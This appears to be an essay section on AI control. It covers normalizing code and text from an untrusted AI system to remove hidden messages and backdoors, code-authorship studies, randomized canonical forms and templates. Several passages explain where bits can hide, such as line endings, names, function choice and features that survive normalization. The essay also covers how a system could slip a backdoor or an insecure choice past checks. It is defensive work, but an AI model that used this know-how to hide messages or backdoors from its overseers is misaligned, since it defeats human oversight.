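The receiver starts with the characters. Windows programs traditionally end a line with two invisible characters and most others with one, so the endings of these six lines can carry six bits, and an optional space at the end of each line can carry six more. A simple program can make the endings uniform and delete the spaces. Letters are harder to check by eye, because a Cyrillic а looks like a Latin a but makes a different name. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson showed that invisible characters meant for right-to-left writing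 can make code appear on screen in a different order from the one the compiler reads. It is safest to reject outright any code that contains lookalike letters or these direction-changing characters.

Next comes a formatter. gofmt, the standard one for Go, puts each statement on its own line, fixes the spacing and removes the unnecessary brackets around the condition. Many Python programmers use Black for the same purpose. Both leave the author some choices. gofmt keeps one blank line wherever the author left one or more between statements. Black puts each item of a list on its own line if the author typed a comma after the last item, and otherwise puts a short list on one line. The receiver can remove these choices by printing the program again from its syntax tree, the compiler's record of how the parts of the program fit together. The tree doesn't record blank lines.

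The receiver then deletes the comments, which can hold any text. It has to keep the few Go comments that are instructions, such as `//go:build linux`, which restricts a file to Linux. Reviewers lose the explanations, though a misleading explanation from an untrusted system could be worse than none.

Names can also carry a message. If the author can pick each of the five local names from 1,000 plausible ones, they hold about 50 bits. A program can instead number the names in order of appearance:

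```go
func countAbove(v0 []int, v1 int) int {
	v2 := 0
	v3 := len(v0)
	for v4 := 0; v4 < v3; v4++ {
		if v0[v4] > v1 {
			v2 += 1
		}
	}
	return v2
}
```

The function keeps its own name because other code calls it, so the receiver should choose that name in the request.

Renaming is easy to get wrong. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether language models can recognize who wrote a piece of code, normalized 3,084 short Python solutions in much this way. One version of its normalizer missed some names, and a later one broke programs that imported libraries inside a function. Receivers should therefore test a program again after normalizing it. The final version left all quoted text, including error messages, unchanged.

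An author could also declare `n` before `total`, since neither depends on the other. Sorting the two lines alphabetically after the renaming doesn't remove this difference. If `n` comes first, the lines become `v2 := len(v0)` and `v3 := 0`, which are already in alphabetical order, like the two lines above. The normalizer has to sort by the right-hand sides first and number the names afterwards. If two variables both start at 0, their right-hand sides tie, and the normalizer has to compare how the rest of the function uses them. In general this is the same problem as labelling a graph. The method is safe only for declarations with no other effects, such as printing.

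Finally, the receiver compiles the function with a reproducible toolchain and keeps the binary. `total += 1` and `total++` become the same instruction, and the local names disappear if the receiver leaves out the debugging data. The earlier steps still matter, because a Go binary records which source line each instruction came from, for use in crash reports, and an extra blank line changes those records. The receiver also needs to keep the source code for reviewers.

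None of these steps changes the algorithm. The function could go through the list backwards, subtract the number of readings at or below the limit from the length of the list, or sort a copy and search it for the limit. If a program had 1,000 functions, each with 16 such versions that compiled differently, the choice of versions could encode 4,000 bits, or about 500 characters.

### Recognizing the author after normalization

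Studies of code authorship provide some evidence of how much survives normalization. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) used 32,000 C programs from eight models. Its classifier picked the right model out of five 95.4% of the time and distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o 97.6% of the time.

Comments make it easier to identify which model wrote a program. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, had four models solve 2,869 programming problems in four languages, producing 91,804 programs with and without comments. On problems not used in training, their classifier identified the right model for 92.7% of programs without comments and 98.4% of programs with them. When they trained it on the other three languages and tested it on Python, its accuracy was 69.7% without comments and 93.5% with them, so a model's commenting habits seem to carry over between languages.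 The models wrote the two sets separately, so these differences do not show exactly how much deleting the comments from a given program would reduce the classifier's accuracy.

Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, tested the same programs before and after rewriting. They collected 50,000 JavaScript programs, 2,500 from each of 20 models. One tool shortened the names. Another scrambled the programs, and a further tool then partly restored them. The accuracy of their own classifier was:

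| Models to choose from | Original programs | Names shortened | Scrambled and partly restored | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all from OpenAI | 95.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 20% |
| 10 | 93.6% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 10% |
| 20 | 86.0% | 83.6% | 79.9% | 5% |

Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies more on the programs' structure than on their surface. Their measure of how similarly two programs pass values between variables, scored from 0 to 1, supports this. Two programs by GPT-4o typically scored 0.46, while one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-5 typically scored 0.11. But the classifier may also have used error messages and the choice of libraries, which shortening names normally leaves in place. It may also have trained on other solutions to the tasks in its test, because each model solved every task ten times. On 500 programs for new tasks, accuracy fell by only one or two points,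 but that check used programs in their original form, a different classifier and only five models.

*Style, Not Self* argues that language models with no special training succeed at this task because of surface cues. The two results are compatible, since a classifier trained on thousands of examples can learn patterns that an untrained judge would miss. Removing comments and names may therefore be enough to stop one model from casually recognizing another's work, for example when it reviews code, but not to stop someone who trains a classifier for the purpose.

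All these classifiers choose from a fixed list of models. *AICD Bench* (2026) describes telling individual models apart as increasingly impractical as their number grows, and proposes identifying families of related models instead.

The evidence for binaries comes from programs written by humans. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015, presented at a conference in 2018), Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues compiled contest entries and tried to identify who wrote them. They identified the right programmer for 96% of binaries when there were 100 candidates, and for 83% when there were 600. With 100 candidates, accuracy was 89% under the compiler's strongest optimization, and 72% without the symbol table, which lists names from the source code.

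Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on similar contest entries in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* and found a much weaker effect, with 63% accuracy for 100 contestants. They traced much of the signal to a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions but had also treated stored data as code. Of the 33 most useful disassembler features, 29 came from such data. Some contained the name of the source file, which included the contestant's username and which the compiler had copied into the binary.

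When Ali and colleagues limited the tool to the real code, accuracy for 20 contestants fell from 82% to 68%, and to 54–57% for optimized binaries. That is still more than ten times as accurate as guessing. But these binaries still had their symbol tables, which the other tools could read, so the code alone may reveal less. A receiver who compiles a program to remove traces of its author should also remove file names and symbols.

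These accuracies are a poor guide to how much an author could hide on purpose. Identifying one model out of 20 takes only 4.3 bits, and the models were presumably not trying to leave a mark. *MATRIX* (2026) describes a watermark that stores data in generated code in two ways, with enough redundancy to survive some damage. The paper reports that the watermark survives variable renaming and automatic restructuring by fixed rules, and can still be detected reliably after another language model rewrites the code. An earlier watermark, SWEET, fails after renaming or reformatting because it depends on how the text divides into tokens. An untrusted system that knew the receiver's normalizer could similarly hide a message in features that the normalizer leaves unchanged.

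### A fixed form or a random one

The receiver can also change the required form at random. This approach was discussed on the forum LessWrong, starting from Fischer's (2024) post *How to safely use an optimizer*, which is about getting useful answers from a powerful system that may have its own goals. The receiver picks a random hash function that assigns every possible answer a number from 1 to m, and accepts only correct answers with the number 1. If there are 10¹⁸ acceptable programs, a million of them dangerous, and m is 10¹², then about a million acceptable programs remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in a million.

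The method works only if dangerous answers are rare among acceptable ones, and the receiver has to guess a suitable m. If the answer is a program, a system could also keep adding spaces to a dangerous one until the hash came out right, which would take about 10¹² attempts. The receiver can prevent this by normalizing the program before hashing it, but the system can still vary whatever the normalizer leaves unchanged.

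One commenter asked how anyone could rule out a backdoor that depends on one particular way of writing a valid program, together with a subtle compiler bug and an exact timing fault in the hardware. Fischer replied that such backdoors should be very rare among valid implementations, and that his method is meant for backdoors that are rare in this way. The commenter then suggested rules, such as making the system declare variables as late as possible and use only three registers in one part of a program, and do the opposite in another. Fischer asked whether the aim was to force the code into a canonical form and so remove a malicious system's freedom. The commenter described the idea as "changing canon randomly".

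A fixed form is easier for others to check, but its rules are public, so a system can plan for them. If a backdoor needed ten functions in a particular order in memory, a system might find function names or sizes that make the linker produce that order. If the receiver shuffled the functions at random after the program arrived, that order would come up about once in 3.6 million builds. The receiver could then publish the seed so that others could repeat the build. Announcing the random rule before the system writes the code, as the commenter suggested, gives less protection because the system can look for a backdoor that works under that rule. Neither approach affects a backdoor made of ordinary instructions.

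The writer gwern raised a more basic objection. In his scenario, people ask an AI system for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan includes a database. Nobody sets a password, so strangers copy the data, including the AI system itself. The system didn't have to plot this, because security is hard and plans are insecure by default. gwern then supposed that the system could make just one choice unnoticed. MongoDB and PostgreSQL are both respectable databases, but the system could pick MongoDB because, by his account, its default settings were less secure.

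Another commenter replied that this choice amounts to far more than one bit in Fischer's method. If two programs remain after the random selection, the system can pick either, but it cannot control how they differ. The reply is correct, but how much this helps depends on how common the flaw is. Suppose half of all acceptable programs use the insecure database. One program picked at random is then insecure half the time. If two remain, at least one is insecure 75% of the time, and if ten remain, 99.9% of the time. If a backdoor occurs in one valid program in a billion, the chance that at least one of ten programs contains it is only about one in 100 million.

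Random selection therefore works well against rare backdoors, but gwern is right about common mistakes, which would be a problem even if the system weren't hostile. A canonical form doesn't determine which database to use either, so the receiver has to specify it in the request.

### Restricted languages and templates

The receiver can limit the system's choices by deciding more in advance. One mild restriction is to let the system combine only functions from a fixed, approved library. The system can then write the sensor example as a single call, such as `count(readings, above(limit))`. It could still subtract the number of readings at or below the limit from the length of the list, but if the library is small, a few rewrite rules can merge such variants. The receiver also has to trust whoever wrote the library.

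Some small languages allow a true canonical form. One example is regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. The patterns `(a|b)*` and `(a*b*)*` both match any string of a's and b's, including the empty one. A program can convert any such pattern into a finite automaton, a machine that reads one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Each pattern has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from how its states are numbered, and numbering them in the order in which the machine can first reach them makes the result unique. If an AI system writes a pattern for valid postcodes, its canonical form therefore depends only on which strings the pattern accepts.

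The drawback is that regular expressions can't do much. For example, they can't check whether brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. The deterministic automaton can also be enormous. A short pattern for strings of a's and b's whose 30th character from the end is an a needs more than a billion states, so the receiver has to limit the automaton's size.

Forbidding endless loops is not enough to get a canonical form. Even if every program must set the number of repetitions before each loop starts, and therefore always stops, no algorithm can decide in general whether two such programs behave the same.

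A template is the strictest option. The receiver writes the program, including the database, the passwords and the network settings, and leaves a few blanks. If the system picks one of four storage periods and one of eight page layouts, it has five bits of choice. But somebody has to write the template, and the system can't suggest a design that the template's author didn't think of. This is acceptable for routine software but not if the receiver wants a new idea. The receiver could also fix only the parts that affect security and let the system write freely in functions that can't access files or the network.

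### Why prose has no normal form

Prose answers have no comparable normal form, because nobody has a workable rule for when two texts mean the same thing. Suppose two sentences counted as equivalent if the difference between them was too small to matter. "Nearly all patients tolerate the drug" would then be equivalent to "most patients tolerate the drug", which would be equivalent to "many patients tolerate the drug". After a few more steps, the first sentence would be equivalent to "some patients tolerate the drug", which claims much less.

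"90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die" express the same statistic, but people react to them differently, so converting one into the other would change how the text affects readers.

A receiver can still remove invisible characters, standardize the spelling, or have a trusted model paraphrase the text. Paraphrasing will probably destroy a message hidden in the choice of words, but the original author still decides which facts to include and what to recommend. If the question allows it, the receiver can ask for a number, a date or a choice from a list instead of free text.
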